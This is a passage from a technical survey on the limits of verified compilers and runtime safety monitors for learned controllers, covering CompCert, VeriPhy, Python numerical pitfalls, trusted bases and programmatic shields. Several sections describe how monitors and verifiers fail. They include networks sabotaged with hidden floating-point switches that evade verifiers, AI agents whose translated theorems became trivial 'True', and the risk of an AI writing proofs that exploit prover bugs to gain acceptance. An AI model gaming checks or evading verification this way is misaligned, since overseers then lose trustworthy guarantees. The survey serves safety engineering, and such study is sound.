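Yang and colleagues also used Csmith to test CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found that it could generate wrong code. The errors came from parts of the compiler that the proof did not cover. In one case, an unverified early stage mishandled a comparison between −1 and a value that was always 0 or 1. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of that stage. The next version was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues found no wrong code, after testing it for six years of processor time.

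A clean result from one test generator is limited evidence that a compiler is correct. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that after Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many more. Each generator produces only certain kinds of program, so some parts of a compiler are never tested properly. A later tool that concentrates on loops found 122 more bugs in GCC, LLVM and other compilers (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*). The evidence for CompCert is stronger because it includes a proof as well as test results.

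Ordinary compilers still contain many errors. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM from a 72-hour testing campaign, although these were crashes and other compiler failures, not wrong code. NVIDIA's *ptxas* produces machine code for graphics processors, which often run neural networks. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (2026), an engineer working with AI agents describes finding 40 programs in three days that *ptxas* mistranslates, and about 80 within another week, though some probably share the same underlying bug. If such an error corrupted a learned controller, a correct runtime monitor would still catch the unsafe actions, but there is no such backup for an error in the monitor's own machine code.

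### Where verified compilers still fail

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert up to then. None were in the verified parts. Most were in the final stage, where unverified code expands some instructions and prints the program as text for a separate assembler. One error in the code that copies blocks of memory affected four processor architectures and caused CompCert to produce incorrect programs without a warning.

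CakeML generates machine code directly, so it doesn't have this unverified printing stage. But CompCert and CakeML have each mishandled a limit on the size of the numbers an instruction can hold, CakeML on the MIPS-64 architecture. A compiler proof relies on a description of the processor, and that description can contain errors even if every step of the proof is correct.

Monniaux and Boulmé suggest moving the complicated decisions about memory copies into verified code. Berard and Kreckel describe such a change in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). Their company, Framatome, uses CompCert for software that shuts down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers draw a diagram of the control functions, a generator turns it into C code, and an independent program checks the code against the diagram before CompCert compiles it.

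The improved compiler uses a proved method to split each memory copy into simple steps, leaving only a one-to-one translation of those steps unproved. It also combines neighbouring copies, which made the affected functions run 1.64 times as fast on average. The improvements are not yet part of Framatome's regular toolchain. Certified compilation justifies trusting the simulations and checks that engineers run on the diagrams, but Berard and Kreckel stress that it will not replace testing the complete control system.

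### Compilers and proofs written by AI

AI systems now write compilers, and testing such a compiler gives a different kind of assurance from proving it correct. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, examined an unverified C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. In an earlier test, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 from a second generator. An OpenAI coding model then fixed 11 bugs that Regehr isolated. About 200,000 further tests with each generator found no more mistranslations, but Regehr expects more bugs in parts of C that the generators don't cover.

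Other researchers also have AI systems write the proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 7,800 lines of proof for one stage of a verified compiler in roughly 96 hours. Claude used a similar proof as a template, which had taken human experts several months to write. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a complete compiler for which a coding agent wrote both the code and the proofs. The developer relied on the proof checker instead of reading the verified code.

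A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the developer needs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CompCert4Lean*, when AI agents moved CompCert's verified core from the Rocq prover to Lean, another prover. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements. The translated files compiled, but an audit found that 1,091 of the theorem statements had become "True", which is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing about the compiler. The team had the statements repaired before the main proof work began, and the agents then completed all 4,908 proofs. The whole project took about six weeks.

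## Where does an unverified Python implementation fall short?

VeriPhy's safety proof extends to the machine code, but the proofs for most research systems stop earlier. A typical example is the adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues, which relaxes its limits as it measures the plant. KeYmaera X has checked the proofs of the shield's rules, but the program that applies them is unverified Python.

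### From the specification to a Python check

A designer describes the shield in one file, which contains the controller, the plant, the invariant and the permitted ways of estimating unknown quantities. Feng and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns this file into formulas for KeYmaera X to prove and into a program that runs as the shield. KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in about two minutes on a laptop.

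The monitor finds the branch of the controller that matches the learner's action and accepts the action if every test on that branch is true. The train's braking branch has no test, so the monitor always accepts braking.

The paper defines this translation mathematically, with real numbers as values. A Python program has to use computer numbers instead, and the paper does not name the type. The software archive that Feng and colleagues published with the paper lists Python as its language, and the paper calls the code unoptimized. It is still fast:

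| Task | Share of training time | Shield's time per step | Part spent on estimating bounds | Size of monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed track | 14.3% | 2.44 ms | 2.38 ms | 85 |
| Train on varied tracks | 2.5% | 0.38 ms | 0.32 ms | 85 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.8% | 0.53 ms | 0.48 ms | 84 |
| Aircraft | 7.2% | 1.02 ms | 0.79 ms | 180 |

The last column counts the variables, numbers and operations in the generated code. Checking an action takes at most about a quarter of a millisecond. Most of the overhead comes from the statistics and grows with the number of measurements the shield combines.

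### What the proofs cover

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every permitted action preserves the invariant, and a permitted action always exists | proofs checked by KeYmaera X |
| A run of the shield's algorithm stays safe with at least the chosen probability | a proof sketch on paper |
| The Python program carries out this algorithm correctly | no proof |
| Learners with a shield did not crash | simulations, with three training runs per task |
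| The overhead stays below 15% | measurements during training |

Feng and colleagues call their guarantee "end-to-end". This is fair for the algorithm, since the theorem covers the learner's choices, the statistical estimates and the motion of the plant. The theorem doesn't cover the code, however, because it treats the monitor as a mathematical function.

The gap allows several kinds of error. The numerical examples in the next few paragraphs are illustrations, not reported bugs in this program.

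### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number, also called *single precision*, has 24 binary digits of accuracy. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again. If $x$ and the limit are both 16,777,216, the condition $x + 1 \le \textit{limit}$ is false for real numbers, but the program evaluates it as true.

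Python's own floating-point numbers use 64 bits and have the same problem only from about 9 quadrillion. But neural-network libraries commonly use 32 bits, so a value can lose digits before it reaches the monitor.

How much this matters depends on what the number measures. If $x$ is a distance in micrometres, the error is one micrometre at a distance of 16.8 metres, which is harmless. The error matters more for clocks. Many programs store the time as seconds since 1970, now about 1.8 billion, and single-precision numbers of that size are 128 seconds apart. If a program subtracts two such readings to get the length of a control cycle, it will nearly always get zero, so a check for late cycles will pass even when cycles are late.

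The adaptive shield also has to subtract small numbers from its safety budget. Suppose the budget is $10^{-3}$ and each estimate uses $5 \times 10^{-11}$ of it. In single precision, the subtraction would leave the budget unchanged, and the shield could keep making estimates forever. At one estimate per second, the budget should run out after about 230 days.

### Missing values and overflow

A failed sensor reading or an invalid calculation often enters a program as *NaN*, which stands for "not a number". Asking whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to anything gives the answer "false". These two rules are equivalent for real numbers:

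```python
if distance < limit:
    brake()

if not (distance >= limit):
    brake()
```

If `distance` is NaN, the first rule does not brake and the second does. The two rules are equivalent in dL, because its variables always have real values.

The train's monitor has the safer form because it lets the train accelerate only if a comparison is true. The shield's algorithm also adopts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one, and since any comparison with NaN is false, it then keeps the old bound. But a small change in the code, such as swapping two arguments, can change the result. The train's controller keeps the smaller of two bounds, and their order makes no difference in the model, but in Python `min(5, nan)` gives 5 and `min(nan, 5)` gives NaN.

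Integers can also overflow without an error message in NumPy, the most widely used Python library for numerical arrays. NumPy stores them in a fixed number of bits, whereas Python's built-in integers can grow without limit.

Suppose a program stores a train's position in micrometres as a 32-bit NumPy integer. The train is at 1,900 metres, needs 450 metres to stop and must not pass the 2,000-metre mark. The sum, 2.35 billion micrometres, is too large for a 32-bit integer and wraps around to about −1.94 billion, so the program calculates that the train would stop well before the mark. A developer who tested the same function with ordinary Python integers would get the right answer and might never notice the problem.

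### Checks that disappear

Python has an `assert` statement, which stops the program with an error if a condition is false. It looks like a natural way to write a monitor:

```python
assert monitor(state, action)
```

According to Python's language reference, the compiler produces no code for an `assert` statement if the user requests optimization with the option `-O`. Despite its name, the option's effect is to remove assertions and other debugging code. On Python's issue tracker, ncoghlan (2013) explained that the developers already apply every optimization they consider safe without it.

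A programmer may even disable assertions on purpose. The tutorial site Real Python teaches readers to keep them during development and disable them when preparing code for production. This is reasonable advice for ordinary debugging checks, but it would leave a monitor written as an assertion active in the simulator and disabled on the real machine.

Feng and colleagues' published algorithm asserts that every bound has a value. Removing this assertion would do no harm, because the specification language already ensures this. The algorithm checks the action itself with an ordinary "if" and substitutes the fallback if the check fails. This is better than an assertion, even with assertions enabled, because a failed assertion would stop the program and leave the train without a new command.

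### Copying errors

When someone copies a proved rule into a program by hand, a single wrong sign or missing condition can mean that the proof no longer applies to the program. The paper on adaptive shields contains a real example, in a task where a robot must cross a river by a bridge.

The printed specification allows the robot to move along the river at any speed as long as it is not also moving across the river. This is harmless on the bank, but on the bridge it would let the robot step off sideways, because the bridge extends one metre either side of its centre and the robot can move two metres in a cycle. The KeYmaera X formulas in a later appendix include the missing condition that the robot must still be on the bridge when the cycle ends.

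The compiler generates the formulas and the program from the same file, so the error may affect only the printed figure. But a developer who copied the rule from the figure into code would reproduce the error. Random tests would be unlikely to find it, because the model treats the river as a line without width and the robot would have to end a cycle exactly on that line.

Hunt and colleagues' paper has a similar slip. The formula in its introductory example requires $x - o > \epsilon$, but the explanation of the formula has $x - o < \epsilon$. Units are another risk, because an ordinary Python number does not record whether it is in metres or millimetres.

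Automatic translation helps only if the translator is reliable. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written laboratory safety rules into monitors for robots, without a proof that the translation is correct. On rules from sources it had not been trained on, the generated monitor's condition exactly matched the human annotators' condition in only about 23% of cases. In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% with monitors from the untrained base model and 23.8% with the full system, which is an improvement but far from a guarantee.

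### Decisions that come too late

The train's proof assumes that at most one second passes between decisions. Python cannot guarantee this, because it sometimes pauses to reclaim memory and the operating system may give the processor to another program.

Suppose a train on level track is moving at 30 m/s and can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s². With decisions one second apart, it may accelerate if it has at least 176.5 metres left. If a pause delays the next decision by half a second, the train will need 211.5 metres to stop, so if it began to accelerate with exactly 176.5 metres left, it would overshoot by 35 metres.

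Feng and colleagues' measurements do not rule this out. The average of 2.44 milliseconds is far less than a second, but a safety argument must rest on the longest delay, and the paper gives only averages. Simulation cannot expose the problem either, because simulated time stops while Python calculates.

Other shields have less time to spare. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specification* (2025) describes shields that adapt while the machine runs, taking between a fraction of a second and a few seconds at each step. A few seconds would be too long for the corridor robot, which would need an answer within 0.22 seconds.

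### Verified networks that failed when deployed

Researchers have documented the gap between real-number arithmetic and computer arithmetic most clearly for neural networks. A *neural-network verifier* tries to prove a property of a trained network, for example that small changes to an image will not change the network's answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented an efficient way to find cases where rounding made two verifiers' conclusions wrong.

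Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. Their method works because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, adding 512 ones, then 16,777,216, then −16,777,216 in single precision gives 512. If 16,777,216 comes before the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result is 0. Numerical libraries choose the order for speed, and it can change with the processor or the batch size.

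The team hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits to switch its answers from right to wrong. The network was 98.11% accurate in some settings and 0.11% accurate in others. One version failed on a graphics processor when given one image at a time but worked on the same processor when given ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested the networks with eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the switch that responded to a change of precision and the best-hidden of the switches that responded to the order of addition, although none of the team's eight test environments triggered the second switch.

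These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary rounding would rarely make nearly every right answer wrong. A runtime monitor would also still reject the network's unsafe actions. The danger is greater when the monitor relies on a network for its information. Hunt and colleagues' theorem, for example, assumes a limit on the object detector's error. Even if a verifier had established that limit, the detector could exceed it on the robot's own computer.

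Some of these verifiers use interval arithmetic, as VeriPhy does, but they calculate intervals for the ideal network. The computer later runs a separate calculation without intervals, perhaps in another order, and its result can disagree with them. VeriPhy's monitor avoids this problem because it makes its decision from the intervals themselves. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds also hold for a deployed network if the verifier follows the exact order, precision and rounding rules of the computer that runs it. That computer must always add in the same order, and many graphics processors do not. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses networks as they run in floating point.

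### What a crash-free simulation can establish

None of the simulated machines crashed with adaptive shields. This is evidence that the Python code has no gross errors in the situations simulated, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The aircraft task's three runs had about 30,000 training encounters in total, far too few to test the theorem's limit of 1 crash in 10 million.

The simulations were also not very sensitive to mistakes in the statistics. The aircraft never crashed even with a safety budget a million times larger, so a bug that understated every risk by that factor might have gone unnoticed. In the fixed-track train task, the train never crashed even when Feng and colleagues set the budget to 100%, at which the theorem guarantees nothing. The train with the noisy sensor was a better test because it did crash when the budget was too large.

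The simulator and the shield use the same model, so more trials would not reveal errors in that model. Suppose both use a braking rate of 4 m/s² on level track, but the real brakes manage only 2.5 m/s² in the rain. The shield calculates that a train at 30 m/s needs 112.5 metres to stop, and in the simulator the train always stops in exactly that distance. The real train needs 180 metres in the rain, but even a million simulated runs would produce no crash.

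Simulation can also miss a wrong constant. Feng and colleagues give the required vertical separation in the aircraft task as 500 metres in one sentence and 200 metres in another. If the shield and the simulator's crash test both read this number from the same file, running the simulator won't reveal whether the number is wrong.

A simulator like this can still reveal errors that affect only the monitor or only the simulator, such as a wrong sign in the monitor's code. To find errors in the model, a developer needs independent evidence, such as brake tests on the real train or a simulator that another team has built. The developer can also deliberately change the simulated brakes to see how large an error the shield can tolerate.

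Hunt and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their monitors came from published dL models, and one of their simulated tasks imitates a standard benchmark without using MuJoCo, the benchmark's physics engine. Using MuJoCo would have made the test more independent of the monitor's model.

### When Python is good enough

There is still a good case for Python, because rounding errors are usually far smaller than sensor errors. In the aircraft task, the simulated altitude sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 20 metres. Rounding an altitude of 2,000 metres to single precision changes it by at most 0.06 millimetres, and rounding to double precision changes it hundreds of millions of times less. A team with a limited budget would probably prevent more accidents by improving the sensors or the model than by verifying the arithmetic.

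In simulated training, a monitor failure does little harm, because a crash ends an episode and leaves a record that a developer can investigate. Python makes it easy to connect the shield to learning software, and the monitor is short enough for a person to read line by line. Even VeriPhy's robot used a Python driver to read its distance sensor.

This argument is strongest for rounding. NaN, overflow and a disabled check can reverse a decision, and greater numerical precision does not reduce their effects. The argument is also much weaker when the program controls a machine that could hurt someone. Python is a sensible choice for training in simulation and for trials where a person or a separate device can stop the machine, but a poor choice for the only safeguard on a train.

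### Cheaper remedies than verified compilation

A *safety margin* works well against rounding. If the train's position is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, stopping it a centimetre early makes no noticeable difference. Someone still has to calculate how large the error can become, because dividing by a small number can magnify it, and the train's guard divides by the difference between the braking power and the slope, which may be close to zero. A centimetre's margin also does not help if the distance is NaN or has wrapped around to a large negative number.

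For many monitors, a program can avoid rounding. The train's guard uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the smaller of two numbers, all of which Python's standard `fractions` module computes exactly. The module is slower than floating point, but the formula is short and the train has a whole second to evaluate it. Converting NaN to a fraction raises an error, which the program can catch and treat as a rejection. The module cannot evaluate the function that turns an accepted error probability into a margin for sensor noise, because the results of that function are generally not fractions.

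An *interval library* can handle such functions and include sensor uncertainty. The library must round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, and the program must reject an action when the result is unknown. Without a proof, a developer has to trust that the code does both.

Generating the code from a specification prevents copying errors. If a designer changes a rule in Feng and colleagues' specification, the formulas and the program both change with it. The compiler could still translate the rule wrongly, but checking one compiler for faults is easier than checking every hand-written monitor for new mistakes.

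*Comparison testing* can find some of the remaining errors. A developer runs the Python monitor and an independent version, such as one that uses exact fractions, on the same states and investigates every disagreement. Random states rarely fall close to a limit, so the tests should also include states exactly on the boundary, the largest numbers the program may meet, missing values and special positions such as the middle of the bridge. The tests should run with the same options and number types as the real machine, or they will miss a disabled assertion or a change to single precision. If both versions come from the same specification, comparing them will not reveal errors in that specification.

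None of these methods prevents a late decision. The usual protection is a *watchdog timer*, a separate device that applies the brakes if the program does not send it a signal in time. It works even if Python has stopped, but its timeout must be short enough for the brakes to act within the cycle time assumed in the proof.

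## What must still be trusted, and can shields be compiled with proof too?

VeriPhy's final theorem depends on several parts that nobody has proved correct. They form its *trusted base*, and an error in any of them could make the robot unsafe even though the provers accepted every step.

### VeriPhy's trusted base

Bohrer and colleagues list the first five parts in this table. The other three are assumptions of their theorems.

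| Trusted part | What an error could do |
|---|---|
| cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 | accept a false theorem |
| hand translation of definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 | leave the two provers with theorems about different things |
| parser for proof terms | give the checker a different proof from the one KeYmaera X exported |
| arithmetic solvers | let a false inequality into the safety proof |
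| memory isolation of the learned controller | let the controller overwrite the monitor's data |
| drivers for sensors and motors | give the monitor a wrong distance or the motors a wrong speed |
| exact sensing | allow a speed that is safe at the measured distance but not at the real one |
| description of the processor | make the machine code behave differently from its proof |

The two prover cores have about 12,000 lines of code and are well tested. Isabelle/HOL double-checks the safety proof from KeYmaera X, but the theorems about intervals rely on Isabelle/HOL alone, and the theorems about compilation rely on HOL4 alone.

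The double check doesn't cover the solver's arithmetic. Suppose a designer mistakenly halved the robot's threshold to 2.75 cm, and a faulty solver confirmed that this left enough room for a full cycle at top speed. Both provers would accept the result, and the robot could start a 5.5 cm move with only 3 cm of room. Some solvers produce a proof that another program can check, but Bohrer and colleagues describe making such solvers fast enough as an open problem.

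A translation error could be just as hard to see. The test "at least 5.5 cm" should be true only if the lower end of the distance range passes, so it should not be true for a distance between 3 and 9 cm. If someone copied the definition into HOL4 with the upper end instead, the test would come out true. HOL4 could still prove that the program follows its definition, because the wrong definition would be the only one it had. The parser is less of a worry because the checker prints the statement it has proved, so a person can compare it with the intended one.

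Memory isolation matters more when the controller is a neural network, which usually runs on a large software library. If a bug in that library changed the monitor's stored cycle time from 220 to 22 milliseconds, the threshold would drop from 5.5 cm to 0.55 cm. An operating system can keep the monitor's and controller's memory separate, but then it must also be trusted.

The robot's distance readings came through a Python driver, which the proof doesn't cover. Suppose the driver froze and kept returning 60 cm. The controller monitor would keep allowing full speed, and the plant monitor would detect no fault, since each reading would arrive in time and show plenty of room. The robot would hit the obstacle 2.4 seconds later.

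Verified drivers would reduce this risk, though they cannot repair a broken sensor. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* describes proofs about a driver's source code and a separate proof about the compiler. No single theorem combines these proofs yet, and the linker that connects the driver to other code is unverified.

The program may also exit if it runs out of memory, and the safety theorem does not cover what happens next. If the motors kept following their last command, the robot would drive on with nothing checking its distance. A watchdog timer that stops the motors would help. Bohrer and colleagues suggest generating code that never requests memory while it runs.

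### Where bugs turn up in verified systems

The best evidence about such errors comes from another field. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The team found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
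|---|---|---|
| code and libraries connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| specifications | 2 | a test in a client program could never fail |
| verification tools | 3 | a build tool ignored a crash of the prover and reported success |

None of the bugs the team found in more than eight months of searching were in the verified protocols, which are the rules by which the computers agree on the data. By comparison, one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs.

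Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, the part of the system that in VeriPhy contains the drivers. In one bug, which resembles VeriPhy's memory problem, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

The study covered only three research prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs in other trusted parts. It still gives a developer a good idea of where to test first. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates network messages, interrupts disk writes and feeds the verification tools programs that they should reject. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Similar tests for the corridor robot would supply late, repeated and missing distance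 readings, and would check that the toolchain rejects a model with the 2.75 cm threshold.

A more recent experiment, described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a similar result. An AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash the program through an unverified file parser.

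Prover cores can be wrong too. In July 2026 someone published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's core accepted it, and so did an independent checker called nanoda, according to Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*. According to the release notes for Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the forger had exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's core and one in nanoda.

This shows the limits of VeriPhy's double check. Two independent provers are unlikely to accept the same false proof by accident, but someone who knows a bug in each can write a false proof that both accept. The risk is small with an honest developer, but greater when an AI system writes the proof and its only goal is to get it accepted. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are good at exploiting these bugs. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1*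 (2026) fixed another bug in Lean's core, which a researcher had found with the help of an OpenAI model.

### Shields that start from a formula

To serve as a shield, VeriPhy's program would have to produce the whole set of allowed actions. This is easy if the corridor robot can choose only 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s, because the compiled monitor can check each speed. It would pass all six speeds at 6 cm and only zero at 5 cm. The shield's mask would contain the speeds that pass and leave out any with an "unknown" result. The mask always contains at least one action, because zero passes at every distance.

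With a continuous range of speeds, the program has to calculate the highest allowed speed, which is $d/\varepsilon$ under the more permissive rule $\varepsilon v \le d$. VeriPhy's formulas support addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not division, so one solution is to let unverified code calculate the limit and have verified code check it.

At 5 cm, the distance is 50,000 micrometres and the cycle time is 220 milliseconds. Dividing gives about 227.3 mm/s, which must be rounded down to 227 to pass the check, since $220 \times 227 = 49{,}940$ is below 50,000 and $220 \times 228 = 50{,}160$ is above it. Every lower speed also satisfies the rule, so checking 227 is enough to justify the whole range from 0 to 227 mm/s. If the check fails, the shield can allow only a speed of zero.

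Other rules may need more than one check. In the rule that Hunt and colleagues use for a vehicle with a camera, the required distance is a quadratic function of the acceleration whose graph curves upwards. Over any range of accelerations, the required distance is therefore largest at one of the two ends, so if both ends pass the check, every acceleration between them does too.

Even if the mask is correct, the network's software might not apply it correctly. The simplest remedy is to put a verified monitor behind the shield. Safety then depends on the monitor, so the mask needs no proof. A faulty mask could hide useful actions or let through bad ones that the monitor replaces, which would harm learning and performance but not safety. For a shield derived from a dL formula, this is probably the best design, since the monitor is short and VeriPhy can already compile it.

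### Shields that start from a table

A shield computed from a safety game can store its allowed actions in a table. Looking up an entry uses only integers, so that step needs no interval arithmetic. But someone must still show that the table is correct and that the program looks up the right entry.

The tool that computes the table does not need a proof if it also outputs the winning region as a *certificate*, which is evidence that a simpler program can check. The checker first confirms that the starting state is in the region. Then, for every state in the region, it confirms that

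- the state is not unsafe;
- the table allows at least one action;
- every possible response to every allowed action leads back into the region.

These conditions are enough to prove safety by the usual induction, so any table that passes is safe in the model, however the tool produced it. The checker goes through the table once and doesn't have to search for a fixed point.

For the earlier vehicle on a road of 100 cells, the region has 299 states, and the checker must test about 700 combinations of state and action. If a faulty tool had included the state right at the wall with speed 2, the checker would find that even slowing down leads to a crash, and would reject the table. It would still accept a table that is too strict, such as one that never lets a stationary vehicle move off.

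A developer could prove the checker correct once and compile it with CakeML, as Bohrer and colleagues did with their proof checker. The lookup code would also need a proof, but the code is short.

Converting sensor readings into table states is harder. Suppose the vehicle is 2.9 cells from the wall at speed 1. If the program rounds this to 3, the table allows speeding up. The vehicle moves two cells and is then 0.9 cells from the wall at speed 2. It can only slow down to speed 1, so it crashes. Rounding down to 2 would have blocked speeding up.

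Rounding down is not always enough. If the real vehicle covers 1.1 cells per step at speed 1, it can go from 2.05 cells to 0.95. After rounding, it has moved from cell 2 to cell 0, but in the model it moves only one cell. The proof has to show that the game includes a matching response for everything the real vehicle can do. A dL proof could establish this for a vehicle that obeys its differential equation, because it can bound how far the vehicle travels in one cycle.

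All of these steps use established techniques, but it is unclear whether anyone has turned a synthesized shield into verified machine code.

### Compact shields written as programs

Some researchers avoid large tables by generating a short program, called a *programmatic shield*. It corrects the network's choice, so it is a runtime monitor in the sense used here.

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) generate a simple controller that imitates the network. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the simple controller outputs $-12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$. A solver then looks for a barrier certificate, here a polynomial $E$ that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or less in every starting state and never increases while the simple controller runs. If the solver finds one, the system can never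 reach an unsafe state under the simple controller.

While the machine runs, the shield predicts the next state. If the network's action would make $E$ positive, the simple controller acts instead. The shield usually adds at most a few per cent to the running time.

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2024), presents a cheaper design called Aegis. In the example of a quadcopter, the earlier method checks a polynomial with 15 terms, up to the fourth power. Aegis only compares the network's command $c$ with the output of a simple controller:

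$$\kappa = -0.48\eta - 1.29\omega, \qquad \text{replace } c \text{ with } \kappa \text{ if } |c - \kappa| > 0.59$$

If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.2$, then $\kappa$ is about $-0.31$. The shield would accept a command of 0.2 but replace 0.4.

Aegis's shields reduced time overhead by a factor of 2.2 and memory use by a factor of 3.9 compared with the earlier shields. They also reduced interventions by a factor of 1.5 on average. In tests on eight control systems, they corrected every unsafe command.

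Both methods verify the simple controller in a model, but they don't verify the code that runs. Shi and colleagues print the shields as short Python-style functions, which could have any of the numerical errors described in the previous section. The model is also less exact than one in dL. Zhu and colleagues calculate each new state by multiplying the current rate of change by the length of the time step and adding the result to the current state. This ignores changes in the rate during the step, so the proof covers only an approximation of the motion, and only at the end of each step.

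Aegis's threshold also needs a safety argument, because a command close to a safe one can still be unsafe. Suppose the corridor robot accepted any speed within 10 cm/s of its fallback speed, zero. At 1 cm from the obstacle, it could drive at 10 cm/s and travel 2.2 cm before the next decision. Aegis chooses its threshold by an optimization that reduces unnecessary interventions, so the proof for the simple controller does not by itself cover the whole shield.

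Given such an argument, Aegis's rule would suit VeriPhy's interval arithmetic well, because a developer could write it as two linear comparisons and the numbers would stay small. The polynomial would be harder to handle. If the program stored the angle in tenths of a degree, $\eta^4$ would exceed the 32-bit limit at angles above 21.5 degrees. The result would then be too imprecise to show that the network's action was safe, so the fallback would take over. The machine would stay safe, but the fallback would override the network more often than necessary.

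### Other routes to trustworthy code

Other toolchains also connect a high-level description to a running program, but they prove different things:

| Toolchain | Starting point | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy | dL model of controller and plant | the machine code keeps the modelled plant safe |
| CompCert | C program | the assembly code behaves as the C program does |
| Vélus | program in Lustre, a language for control software | the assembly code behaves as the Lustre program does |
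| CopilotVerifier | monitor in NASA's Copilot language | the generated C code behaves as the monitor does |
| timed automata to Go | model of a system's timing | the model meets its timing requirements |

Only VeriPhy's proof covers the motion of the plant. The others can still be useful for compiling the rule into code, once a separate proof has shown that the rule is safe.

Vélus builds on CompCert. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) describes how Vélus translates a Lustre program in several stages into a form of C that CompCert accepts. Vélus's developers proved each stage correct in the Coq prover, and the proof covers every program the compiler translates. Bohrer and colleagues considered Lustre as a target for VeriPhy but decided that it differs too much from dL programs.

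CopilotVerifier checks each translation of a Copilot monitor into C separately instead of proving the compiler correct. Copilot monitors observe a machine and call a function, the *handler*, when a condition becomes true. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) explain how the verifier proves that the monitor and its C code start in matching states, still match after every step and call the same handlers with the same values. For a thermostat that averages five temperature readings, one step requires 44 small proofs, which a solver completes automatically.

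The project took just under a year and uncovered several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C code returned 1 for the sign of zero, whereas the language defines it as 0. Checking each output in this way would also suit shield tables, since a developer could keep improving the synthesis tool without proving it correct again.

This approach takes less effort but has a larger trusted base. Scott and colleagues trust the C compiler Clang, the software that models the compiled code and the description of Copilot's behaviour. They also assume that handlers do not overwrite the monitor's memory, much as VeriPhy does for its controller. The verifier examines code compiled without optimizations, so if a developer turns them on for the final version, Clang must be trusted to apply them correctly.

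CopilotVerifier differs most clearly from VeriPhy in how it handles floating-point arithmetic. It proves that the C code performs the same operations as the monitor in the same order. If rounding makes the monitor give a wrong answer, the C code will give the same wrong answer and the proof will still succeed. VeriPhy's intervals prevent such errors, as long as the sensor values are within them.

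NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with monitors that warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The safety case included CopilotVerifier's proof that the monitors' C code was correct, but the evidence about crashes and about time and memory use came from tests.

*From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) describes a toolchain for systems in which the main risk is bad timing. A *timed automaton* is a finite set of states with clocks that limit when the system can move between them. A tool called UPPAAL checks the automaton, and a translator turns it into a Go program. The program includes monitors that check timing while it runs, because it may have to work with older, unverified components. In an industrial case study, these monitors detected delays caused by the older components. UPPAAL checks only the automaton, so the translator and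 the Go compiler must still be trusted unless they are proved correct too.
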